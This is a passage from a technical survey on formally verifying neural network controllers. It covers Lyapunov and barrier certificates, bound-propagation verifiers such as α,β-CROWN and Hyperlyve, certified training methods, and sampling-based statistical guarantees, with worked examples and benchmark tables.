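If V = x², then dV/dt = 2x(x + u), so V decreases on the interval from 1 to 5 if the velocity v = x + u is negative there. The highest value of v on the interval is −0.25, at x = 2, but a verifier starts without this value.

The crudest method bounds each term separately. On the interval, x is at most 5, −2 ReLU(x − 2) is at most 0, and 2 ReLU(x − 4) is at most 2. Adding these to −2.25 gives v ≤ 4.75, which is too loose to prove the condition. The bound is loose because it assumes x = 5 and ReLU(x − 2) = 0, which cannot both be true.

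Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input y ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ U(y − L)/(U − L)

for any α from 0 to 1. The first unit has a negative weight, so an upper bound on v needs its lower line, α(x − 2). The second unit's input ranges from −3 to 1, so its upper line is (x − 1)/4. Substituting both lines gives

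v ≤ −2.75 + 4α + (1.5 − 2α)x

With α = 0, the maximum over the interval is again 4.75. With α = 1, it is 0.75. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the maximum is 0.25. No other α gives a lower maximum, so the result is still inconclusive.

Branch and bound now splits the interval at 3:

- From 1 to 3, the second unit's input is negative, so its output is zero. With α = 0.5, the bound is v ≤ −0.25.
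- From 3 to 5, the first unit's output is exactly x − 2, and the second unit's upper line is (x − 3)/2. The terms in x cancel, leaving v ≤ −1.25.

Both bounds are negative, which proves the condition on the whole interval. Splitting helped because on each half one of the units became exactly linear.

For deeper networks, the program starts at the output and replaces the last layer's units with bounding lines. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the state variables remain. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Sines and products have bounding lines too. For a product of two variables, the line's error at the center of a piece is the product of the piece's two half-widths, so halving both widths cuts the error to a quarter.

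### The α,β-CROWN verifier

α,β-CROWN runs these steps on a graphics processor for tens of thousands of pieces at once. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent, and the β refers to a way of using the constraints that come from splitting on individual units. For control problems, the tool usually splits the region of states instead, as in the example above.

The verifier first runs a gradient search for counterexamples. If it finds none, it computes bounds once for the whole box and then uses branch and bound, searching each unsettled piece for counterexamples as it goes. It can split a piece along its longest side, or along the variable with the largest product of its coefficient in the linear bound and the piece's width in that variable. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

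The tool accepts only boxes, whereas a Lyapunov condition usually has to hold on a curved sublevel set. As an earlier section described, Li and colleagues require V to fall only between a small level c₁ and a larger level c₂. To express this on a box, they have the tool prove that every state in the box satisfies at least one of three inequalities:

- V < c₁
- V > c₂
- dV/dt ≤ −κV

Once the bounds prove one of these inequalities throughout a piece, that piece is finished. In the pendulum example with V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² and c₂ = 0.7, V is close to 3 on a small piece near the corner (1, 1). This is well above c₂, so the piece satisfies the second inequality regardless of how the system behaves there. A separate condition on the faces of the box ensures that trajectories cannot leave through them.

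For continuous time, the tool also needs bounds on ∇V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds these by treating the steps of the gradient calculation as extra layers of the network. It also avoids rerunning the verifier for many trial values of c₁ and c₂. When the search finds a violation near one of the levels, the program moves that level to exclude it. The band between the levels only shrinks, so every piece already proved remains valid.

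### Larger regions, and a limit at six dimensions

The same 2025 work trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together, using a method that draws on Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that rises to 1 at the boundary of the region of attraction. The program samples states on both sides of its current estimate of that boundary and enlarges the training box to contain converging trajectories. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

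The table compares the average volume of the proved regions with the best average from three earlier methods. The last two columns give example verification times in seconds.

| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | New volume | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
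| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Path tracking, large input | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 114 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, small input | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | no result | 76,443 |

Much of the gain in volume comes from the training, since each method produced its own controller and its own V. The earlier methods also used discrete-time models. For the cart-pole, the earlier volume comes from a method that succeeded in one of five runs, while the new method succeeded in all five.

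On problems with two variables, the verifier α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. But its own verification time rose from four seconds to 21 hours when the number of variables increased from two to four.

Proof was much harder in six dimensions. For a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a region 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one, but they checked it only with a gradient search for counterexamples. They did prove that the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant, by showing that V decreases throughout the thin band between 0.2 and 0.20001, so no trajectory can cross the band outwards. That proof took 58 hours and does not show that trajectories inside the set converge.

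One suggested difficulty in verification is the product ∇V · f, which is hard to bound tightly with linear functions. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer gradient searches after training often still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions, although more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region of attraction all converged.

### Proving the conditions region by region

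If V is a ReLU network, the product is much easier to bound, because ∇V is constant on each region where the network is linear. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, finds all these regions and checks each one separately.

A small case shows the idea. Let V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU units computes exactly, and let the closed loop be

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂
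x₂′ = −0.5x₁ − x₂

The regions are the four quadrants. A linear function on a region takes its lowest value at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners is enough to check positivity on the box from −1 to 1. In the first quadrant, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where V is 0, 1, 1 and 2.

The decrease condition holds in each quadrant. In the first, the gradient of V is (1, 1), so dV/dt = −1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Where x₁ is positive and x₂ negative, the gradient is (1, −1) and dV/dt = −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Both expressions are negative throughout their quadrants, and the other two follow by symmetry. The gradient jumps on a wall between regions, but V still changes at the rate given by one of the neighboring regions, so it decreases there too if the checks include the walls.

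For nonlinear dynamics, Hyperlyve bounds ∇V · f using bound propagation and branch and bound. It only needs to approximate f, because V is already exact. Bound propagation works on boxes, which fit slanted regions poorly, so Hyperlyve solves a small linear program to tighten each bound to the region itself.

The program finds the regions by starting in one and crossing each wall into the next. It can then subdivide each region of the first layer independently, which lets many processors work in parallel. In one test, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while neither of the two competing programs finished within an hour.

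A positive definite V of this kind must have a corner at the target, because a linear piece can have a unique minimum only at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting the first layer's biases to zero, so that all the boundaries that layer creates between linear pieces pass through the target.

### How hard the problem is

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because every "no" answer has short evidence, a counterexample, that a program can check quickly. "Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be translated into this one, so no algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result applies even when V is given, whereas Ahmadi and Parrilo's hardness result in the first section concerned deciding whether a system is stable.

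Positivity is hard to check because a network can have exponentially many regions, though the check takes polynomial time if all the regions' corners are given. The decrease condition can be hard to check even on a single region, because with quadratic dynamics it includes the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero somewhere in a polytope.

These results describe the worst case. The network that Yarbrough and colleagues trained for the three-variable Lorenz system had 10,868 regions in its box, and learning and certifying it took 43 seconds.

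### Hyperlyve against other tools

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Fossil, Li and colleagues' two-stage method, and LyZNet, which estimates a region of attraction and checks it with dReal. The table gives the total time in seconds, and each run was limited to one hour. The first two rows use the system from the first section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. The range of x₁ is ten times as wide in the second row as in the first.

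| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polynomial V, small box | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| No polynomial V, large box | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-joint arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable result | 3,194 |
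| Epidemic | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 112 | not run | not run | 10 |
| Epidemic | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

Fossil and Hyperlyve prove the inequalities on a box that the user supplies, while LyZNet and the two-stage method search for a region of attraction and certify the one they find. Fossil and the two-stage method can also design a controller, but Hyperlyve cannot, so every tool received a closed-loop system with its controller already fixed.

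Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified and note that it is usually much larger than a discovered region. But their algorithm never checks that trajectories stay in the box. As in the earlier pendulum example, the inequalities therefore prove convergence only from a sublevel set that fits inside the box.

In another test, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and the newer verifier Vibecheck had to prove the same conditions for the same V. For the two-joint arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds and the other two timed out after an hour. For the epidemic models with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve took about 3 seconds and the others again timed out. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, at 8.4 seconds against 11.7. This test isolates the verifiers better than the table does, although the candidates came from Hyperlyve's training loop, which may favor it.

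### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition gives a more independent comparison, because the organizers run every tool themselves. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report the results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). One benchmark used a Lyapunov function and a neural controller for a planar quadrotor. In each of its 80 problems, the tools had to determine whether the stability condition holds in a randomly chosen ring between two levels of V.

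α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools, NNV and PyRAT, found nine and eight of the counterexamples but proved nothing. No other tool solved a single problem.

The quadrotor is the same kind of system that took Li and colleagues 58 hours, but the benchmark is easier because a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, which leaves no sines to bound. The proofs therefore apply only to that network.

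A second benchmark covered learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 of its problems, half of them with proofs.

### Closing the gap around the target

Most of these proofs leave out a small neighborhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out a cube of half-width 10⁻⁶, and report corresponding radii of about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, 10⁻² for LyZNet and, after rescaling, 0.1 for the two-stage method. A piecewise linear V has an advantage here because its rate of decrease shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, while that of a smooth V typically shrinks with the square of the distance.

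Li and colleagues argue that the training method of Chang and colleagues allows a fault that this gap can hide. The method does not force the controller to give the output that would keep the system at rest at the target, so the target may not be an equilibrium.

Using smaller pieces is not enough to prove the condition over the whole region. The piece that contains the target never passes, because dV/dt is zero at the target. Covering that piece takes a separate argument about the system's behavior near the target.

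The classical argument uses linearization. In the pendulum example from the second section, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.8x₁³ − x₂. Without the cubic term, V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² falls at a rate equal to its own value, so

dV/dt = −V + 0.8x₁³(x₁ + 2x₂)

At distance r from the target, V is at least r²/2 and the last term is at most 1.79r⁴. The quadratic V therefore decreases everywhere in the disc of radius 0.52 around the target, except at the target itself. The set where V is at most 0.13 lies inside that disc. If a learned certificate proves that every trajectory enters this set, the quadratic function proves that the trajectories then converge to the target. According to Liu, an earlier method for learning nearly the whole region of attraction used a quadratic function in this way.

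Liu also cites a later method that makes an ordinary network strictly verifiable, meaning that the network itself satisfies the decrease condition right up to the target, without a separate quadratic function. For a smooth V, this is possible if V and its gradient are zero at the target and its second derivatives there define a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearized system. V then decreases throughout a small ball around the target, and bounds on the higher derivatives give the ball's radius.

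Both methods require the linearized system to be stable, which rules out systems such as x′ = −x³. That system converges to zero, but its linearization is x′ = 0. The anchored networks that Liu proposed in August 2026 cover such cases. As described earlier, they multiply a function known to work near the target by exp(G(x)), where G(x) = N(x) − N(0) and N is a network. For x′ = −x³, the known function can be x², and then

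dV/dt = −x⁴ exp(G)(2 + xG′)

If the slope of G never exceeds 4, dV/dt is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 0.5. The weights affect how large this ball is, but not whether one exists. A solver then has to check only the states outside the ball. Dividing dV/dt by x²V gives −(2 + xG′), which stays close to −2 near the target instead of vanishing, so the solver can also work with a much smaller ball.

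Liu proves this for systems that behave like a stable homogeneous system near the target. In a homogeneous system, scaling the state by a factor s scales the velocity by a fixed power of s. The user must first find and certify the known function for the homogeneous system. This function need not be real-analytic at the target, so the approach also avoids the obstruction that Liu and Fitzsimmons found for tanh networks.

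### Rounding errors and bugs in the verifier

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers usually compute with rounded numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so when a calculation adds terms of size 1, a computed upper bound of −10⁻⁸ does not show that the true bound is negative. One remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which Liu suggests combining with exact fractions in the neighborhood of the target. Another is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

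Tolerances can also leave small gaps in a proof that is complete in theory. Hyperlyve's algorithm discards any region too thin to contain a ball of a chosen minimum radius, treating it as a numerical artifact, so a real region that thin would go unchecked.

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is real. In earlier competitions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it met the specification exactly when the organizers ran the network. Ladner and colleagues point out that this run also involves rounding, whereas many verifiers assume the network's arithmetic is exact.

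Bugs in the verifiers are a more basic concern. In the competition's main track, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result, which could be a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned 3,164 correct results and one incorrect result, which was on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck came second overall with no incorrect results. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their instructions. On the Lyapunov benchmark, only Agate, an early prototype, made errors.

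If two independent verifiers give the same answer, a bug is less likely to have produced it, but the user may have written the condition incorrectly for both. A stronger safeguard against bugs is for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which currently requires evidence only for counterexamples.

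## Training directly on guaranteed bounds

A verifier normally computes its bounds after training, but they can also serve as the training loss, because gradient descent can lower them by adjusting the network's weights. If the loss reaches zero, the bounds prove that the certificate's conditions hold.

### Two losses on one cell

Let q(x) be a quantity that must be negative, such as dV/dt, and divide the region into M cells. With a small margin ε, the two losses are:

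- Sampled: (1/N) Σ max(0, q(xᵢ) + ε)
- Bounded: (1/M) Σ max(0, Q(Cₖ) + ε)

The first sum is over N sampled states and the second is over the cells, where Q(C) is an upper bound on q throughout cell C. If the bounded loss is zero, q is at most −ε at every state in the region.

Take the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example with a narrow band around 0.55, where

q = −2x² + 4x exp(−((x − 0.55)/0.01)²)

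At the two ends, q is −0.5 and −0.72, so samples there contribute nothing to the first loss. For the second loss, we bound each term separately. The first term is at most −0.5 and the second is at most 4 × 0.6 × 1 = 2.4, so Q = 1.9. The true maximum is about 1.6. Smaller cells bring Q closer to that value but never below it, so the second loss stays positive as long as the fault remains.

A bound can also be positive when nothing is wrong. In the previous section, the controller

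u(x) = b − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 2 ReLU(x − 4), with b = −2.25,

kept the velocity x + u at or below −0.25 on the interval from 1 to 5, but the best linear bound on the whole interval was 0.25. Without a margin, the sampled loss is zero here and leaves the controller unchanged. The linear bound equals b + 2.5, so training on it lowers b. At b = −2.6 the bound is −0.1, and the interval passes without a split. In return, the controller pushes 0.35 harder at every state than it did before, although the original controller already met the condition.

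### The training loop

The methods differ in detail, but a full version of the loop has these steps:

1. Divide the region into cells and start from networks that ordinary training has already prepared.
2. Bound every condition on every cell where it applies.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the positive bounds.
4. From time to time, split the cells that still fail.
5. Merge neighboring cells that pass easily.
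6. Stop when every cell passes or the compute budget runs out.

Splitting cells tightens the bounds, and merging them saves memory. Changing the weights can make a cell that passed earlier fail, so the final proof needs bounds computed with the same weights for every cell.

A method can run a verifier during training without including the verifier's bounds in the loss. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a loop that bounds the conditions on each cell and splits the cells that fail, but adds only the centers of those cells to the training data. If the condition holds at a center and the cell failed only because the bound is loose, training on that center does little to tighten the bound.

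### Why loose bounds make training hard

Early in training, a large part of each bound can be overestimation. Suppose one layer of a network computes two copies of x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always zero. Interval bound propagation tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. It therefore treats the copies as unrelated, and for x between −1 and 1 it gives an output between −2 and 2. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce an error that is in the bound but not in the network's output.

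*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this effect for image classifiers. It proves that, in networks without nonlinear units, random initial weights give bounds that loosen polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training on the bounds tightens them because it favors weights whose contributions do not cancel. The bounds are exact for a two-layer network only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Under this condition, if the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² overall input-to-output signs can be chosen freely.

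The same restriction explains why such networks are easier to verify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used interval bounds alone to prove that a classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of at most 2.92% under small changes to the image. A more exact solver lowered this figure only to 2.23%. The restriction also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Mao and colleagues note that classifiers trained on plain interval bounds had consistently outperformed those trained on more precise bounds. Earlier work attributes this to the more precise bounds being harder to optimize.

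How one writes the condition also matters. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example that amounts to bounding

2a²J + 2ab + a² = 2a(b + a(J + 0.5))

for a between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the left side and 0 for the right side, which is enough to prove that the expression is never positive. The right side is better because it combines b with the term in J before multiplying by a.

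### CT-BaB

An image classifier needs bounds only on small neighborhoods of individual images, whereas a Lyapunov function needs them over a whole region. In November 2024, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, introduced CT-BaB, which they believe is the first method to train on bounds for this task. It learns a controller and a Lyapunov function for a known discrete-time system, using the formulation of Yang and colleagues from the second section. The violation at a state x is

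min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x)}

where e(x) measures how far the next state lies outside the box. It is at most zero where V ≥ ρ, or where V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. V is positive definite by construction.

Training could satisfy this condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state has V < ρ. The loss therefore includes a term that lowers V whenever too few random samples have V < ρ. It also includes a small penalty on the worst violation that gradient ascent finds in each cell.

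After each pass through the data, the program halves every cell whose bound is still positive, splitting it along whichever variable gives the two halves the lowest combined loss. On the six-variable planar quadrotor, the number of cells grew from about 46,000 to 29 million, and 95.6% of them passed at the end of training. The verifier α,β-CROWN then split these cells further until it had proved the condition on all of them.

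This loss cannot reach zero because the cell containing the target never passes, as the previous section explained, so the separate verifier is necessary. Barrier conditions do not have this problem because they can hold with a margin throughout the sets where they apply.

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues. The volumes are for the certified regions of attraction, and the total time includes training.

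| System | Variables | Volume: Yang | CT-BaB | Verification: Yang | CT-BaB | Total: Yang | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
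| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

Verification was faster in every case, but bounding millions of cells during training took so long that total time rose in two of the five. Without the saved cells, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 12 hours on the quadrotor with lidar. The bounds do not account for all of the gain in volume, because the two methods also differ in how they encourage large regions.

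The certified regions are still small compared with their boxes. For the planar quadrotor, the certified region fills about 1% of the box, although the target was at least 10%. With lidar, where four of the eight variables are estimation errors, it fills about 0.1%.

CT-BaB also succeeded on the planar drone for which Wu and colleagues had reported the first provably stable controllers. According to Shi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues later found an error in the earlier implementation, and training no longer worked after they fixed it.

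### Barrier functions trained on sets

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that needs no separate verifier. It applies to continuous-time systems with known equations and no controller left to design. The barrier function B must have the usual signs at starting and unsafe states and decrease along trajectories wherever B = 0.

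The last condition applies where B = 0, a surface that moves whenever the weights change. At each training step, the program therefore splits the state space, discards the parts where B provably has no zero, and bounds dB/dt on the rest. It computes bounds using zonotopes, which are the images of boxes under linear maps, often from a higher dimension. Unlike intervals, zonotopes preserve linear relations between variables.

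Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the new method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initializations for each. Every run reached zero loss, with average times of 0.5 to 19 seconds across the systems. On an eight-variable system, Fossil, the counterexample-based tool described earlier, succeeded in 80% of runs and took 48 seconds, compared with 1 second for the new method. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. On one of those four, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

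The results in higher dimensions show little about how well the method scales for neural networks. On every system with four or more variables, the network was a single linear layer, so B was an affine function, w · x + b, with a constant gradient. The certificates with hidden layers all had two or three inputs. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried hidden layers on a four-variable linear system, the success rate fell from 100% to between 30% and 90%, depending on the network and on how finely they split the zero surface.

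A loss of zero proves that no trajectory can go from a starting state to an unsafe one without leaving the given state space. It does not prove that trajectories stay in that space.

### Hard-SAT and systems with random noise

Random noise can push V up at any moment, so a certificate for a noisy system restricts the expected rate of change instead. For one state variable with drift f(x) and noise of strength g(x), this rate is

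V′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

The second term is new. If f(x) = −x, g = 1 and V = x², the rate is −2x² + 1, which is positive when |x| is less than about 0.71. The noise keeps this system moving near its target, so the claim must be that the system reaches a goal set rather than that it settles at a point.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train such reach-avoid certificates with a method called Hard-SAT. V must meet four conditions:

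- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- The expected rate of change is negative at every other state outside the goal.

From every starting state, the system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The expected value of V never exceeds its starting value, which is at most 1. If the system reached an unsafe state first with probability p, the expected value would be at least pβ, so p is at most 1/β. A 95% guarantee requires β = 20. The outer edge of the region counts as unsafe, so the guarantee also covers trajectories that might leave it.

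The loss adds up the bounded violations of all four conditions. Because the rate includes second derivatives, V uses smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLU. For each condition, the program splits only the cells with the largest violations and merges neighboring cells that pass by a chosen margin. The margin needs careful tuning because, if it is too small, the program merges cells that only just pass, and the merged cell can fail again.

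Kong and colleagues measured scaling on a family of systems with linear drift and noise proportional to the state, all with the same stabilizing controller. The table shows averages over five runs for a guarantee of 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 |
| 3 | 7,319 | 640 |
| 4 | 61,228 | 4,241 |
| 5 | 342,208 | 114,282 |

The last figure is almost 32 hours. The four- and five-variable networks were smaller, with 16 units in the second layer instead of 64, so the times would probably have grown faster with networks of equal size. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards, needed 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three, but it was about three times faster than Hard-SAT on a noisy pendulum.

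Hard-SAT can train the controller along with the certificate. The most realistic test used a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward as it changes from hovering to forward flight. The three state variables were airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. The controller had to more than double the airspeed while bringing the rotors from about 60 degrees to about 30, despite random disturbances. Training took nearly 23 hours and ended with 167,411 cells. The proof guarantees that the aircraft reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95%, and every simulated flight did so. Like the reach-while-avoid certificates described earlier, this one does not cover what happens after the aircraft reaches the goal.

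For high-dimensional systems, Kong and colleagues switch to a sampling method with a weaker guarantee. With other conditions or extra structure, guaranteed bounds can work in higher dimensions. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes, using bounds to prove contraction, meaning that trajectories converge towards one another. Their guarantee applies only while the trajectories stay in the certified region, and contraction alone does not keep them there.

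Much larger systems can be certified if they are monotone, meaning that a larger state always leads to a next state at least as large. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* reports a safety certificate for an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every larger state is unsafe too.

### When the loss stays above zero

A positive bound on a cell may mean that a condition is violated there, or only that the bound is loose. If a gradient search finds no counterexample in the cell, the program can freeze the weights and split the cell further, as α,β-CROWN does after CT-BaB. Kong and colleagues prove that if V meets all four conditions strictly and the bounds tighten as the cells shrink, a fine enough partition brings the loss to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a V, or that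 the partition will fit in memory.

Hard-SAT returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its compute limit. In logic solvers, "UNSAT" means no solution exists, but here it means only that training did not finish. The system may still be safe, and training with a larger network, a finer partition or another random start might produce a proof.

The share of cells that pass is not a probability of safety. If we divide the interval in the band example into 200 equal cells, the fault makes only four of them fail, but it stops 23% of starting states from reaching the target. The share of cells that pass also differs from the share of the region's volume that passes, because the cells that still fail are often the ones the program has split most.

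## Guarantees drawn from samples and trajectories

With more than a handful of state variables, there are usually too many cells to bound, and without equations for the system there is nothing to bound. Random samples can still support a weaker guarantee, which takes one of two forms:

- With confidence 1 − δ, the certificate's conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of states.
- With confidence 1 − δ, the conditions fail somewhere along at most a fraction ε of new trajectories.

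Here ε is the share of failures that the guarantee allows, and δ is the chance of drawing samples so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false. Only the second form is directly about runs of the system. The share of states with a fault can differ widely from the share of trajectories that fail. In the earlier example with a narrow band, a fault at about 1% of states stops 23% of trajectories from reaching the target. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) classifies both forms as statistical, unlike guarantees based on slope limits or on structure such as monotonicity.

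### Testing a finished candidate

The simplest method is to test a trained candidate on new, independent samples. If the conditions fail on more than a fraction ε of states, the chance that N samples all pass is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−εN). If N = ln(1/δ)/ε samples all pass, we can therefore say with confidence at least 1 − δ that the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of states. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.001, this takes about 20,700 samples, regardless of the number of state variables.

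Conformal prediction extends this test to candidates that fail at some samples. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, use it for networks that imitate demonstrated robot motions. They train each network together with a Lyapunov function and a barrier function, and retrain on counterexamples until a random search finds no more. Then they draw new states and score each by its worst violation of any condition. From the sorted scores, they compute a level p such that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all states score above p. The certificates pass if p is zero or negative. Otherwise, p bounds the size of the violations at all but a fraction ε of states.

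The certificates for eight handwriting motions and one three-dimensional motion passed with ε and δ both at most 0.01. This is a modest standard, since 459 samples without a failure meet it. Binny and colleagues describe navigation from inside the barrier function's safe set as formally guaranteed, but their test limits only the share of states that fail, so a trajectory from inside that set could still pass through one. They acknowledge that the region of attraction is unknown. They chose sampling because verifiers scale poorly to deep networks, but their systems have only two or three state variables, so a full proof might have been possible.

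### The scenario approach

The simple count above is valid only if the test samples played no part in training. A network with enough weights could satisfy the conditions at all 20,700 samples and break them in between. The scenario approach allows the same samples to determine the candidate, provided that finding it is a convex optimization problem with d unknowns, in which each sample adds constraints. The guarantee then needs

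N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

samples. The number d appears because, in general, at most d samples hold the solution in place. With two unknowns, for example, the lowest point of a region bounded by straight lines is usually a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line does not move it. The other samples therefore act much like a fresh test.

For δ = 10⁻⁹, d = 50 and ε = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 20.7, so the formula gives 2 × 70.7/0.001, or about 141,000 samples. Accepting lower confidence, with δ = 10⁻³, would reduce that number by only a fifth, while halving ε would double it.

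The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of state variables grows, even though that number does not appear in the formula. A cube that fills 0.1% of a two-variable box spans about 3% of each variable's range. In a ten-variable box, a cube with the same share of the volume spans half of each range.

Kong and colleagues use the scenario approach for systems with random noise that are too large for Hard-SAT, their method based on guaranteed bounds. They first train the whole network with an ordinary method such as penalties, then freeze every layer except the last. This gives

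V(x) = Σ θⱼφⱼ(x)

where φⱼ is the output of unit j in the last hidden layer and θⱼ is its weight. The expected rate of change of V is Σ θⱼψⱼ(x), where ψⱼ is the expected rate of change of φⱼ. At a given sample, φⱼ and ψⱼ are fixed numbers, so every condition is a linear inequality in the weights. A linear program can then find the weights, even with a million samples. If the earlier layers could change too, the conditions would not be linear in the unknowns and the theorem would not apply.

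The program also maximizes β, the minimum value that V must have at every unsafe state. Increasing β raises the guaranteed success probability, which is 1 − 1/β.

With a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, the method took 92 seconds on a two-variable system and 94 seconds on a ten-variable one, with ε = 0.00013 for both. On systems with four and five variables, the smaller last hidden layer reduced ε to 0.000056 and the time to about 31 seconds. Hard-SAT took almost 32 hours on the five-variable system. These values of ε are about a quarter smaller than the formula gives, which is consistent with the exact binomial bound that the formula simplifies.

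Kong and colleagues also tried keeping the pre-trained networks fixed and solving only for β. This failed in every case because each network violated a condition at one or more samples. Ordinary training had therefore not produced a valid certificate for any of the systems, including those with two variables.

For the ten-variable system, the program found a β that corresponds to a success probability of 99.9994%. This figure is valid only if the conditions also hold on the remaining 0.013% of states. Otherwise, ε and β do not combine into a success probability for a run, because a run may spend much of its time in those states.

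What ε guarantees also depends on where the samples come from. Kong and colleagues take a tenth of them from each of the starting, goal and unsafe sets and the rest from elsewhere. Uniform sampling would not have worked in ten dimensions, where the starting set fills only about 10⁻¹³ of the region. Because a tenth of the samples come from the starting set, an ε of 0.00013 still allows V to be too high at up to 0.13% of starting states.

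### Counting trajectories instead of states

In the second form of guarantee, each recorded trajectory is a single sample, which fails if the conditions fail anywhere along it. This does not require the equations of the system's dynamics, because the change in V can be computed from consecutive recorded states.

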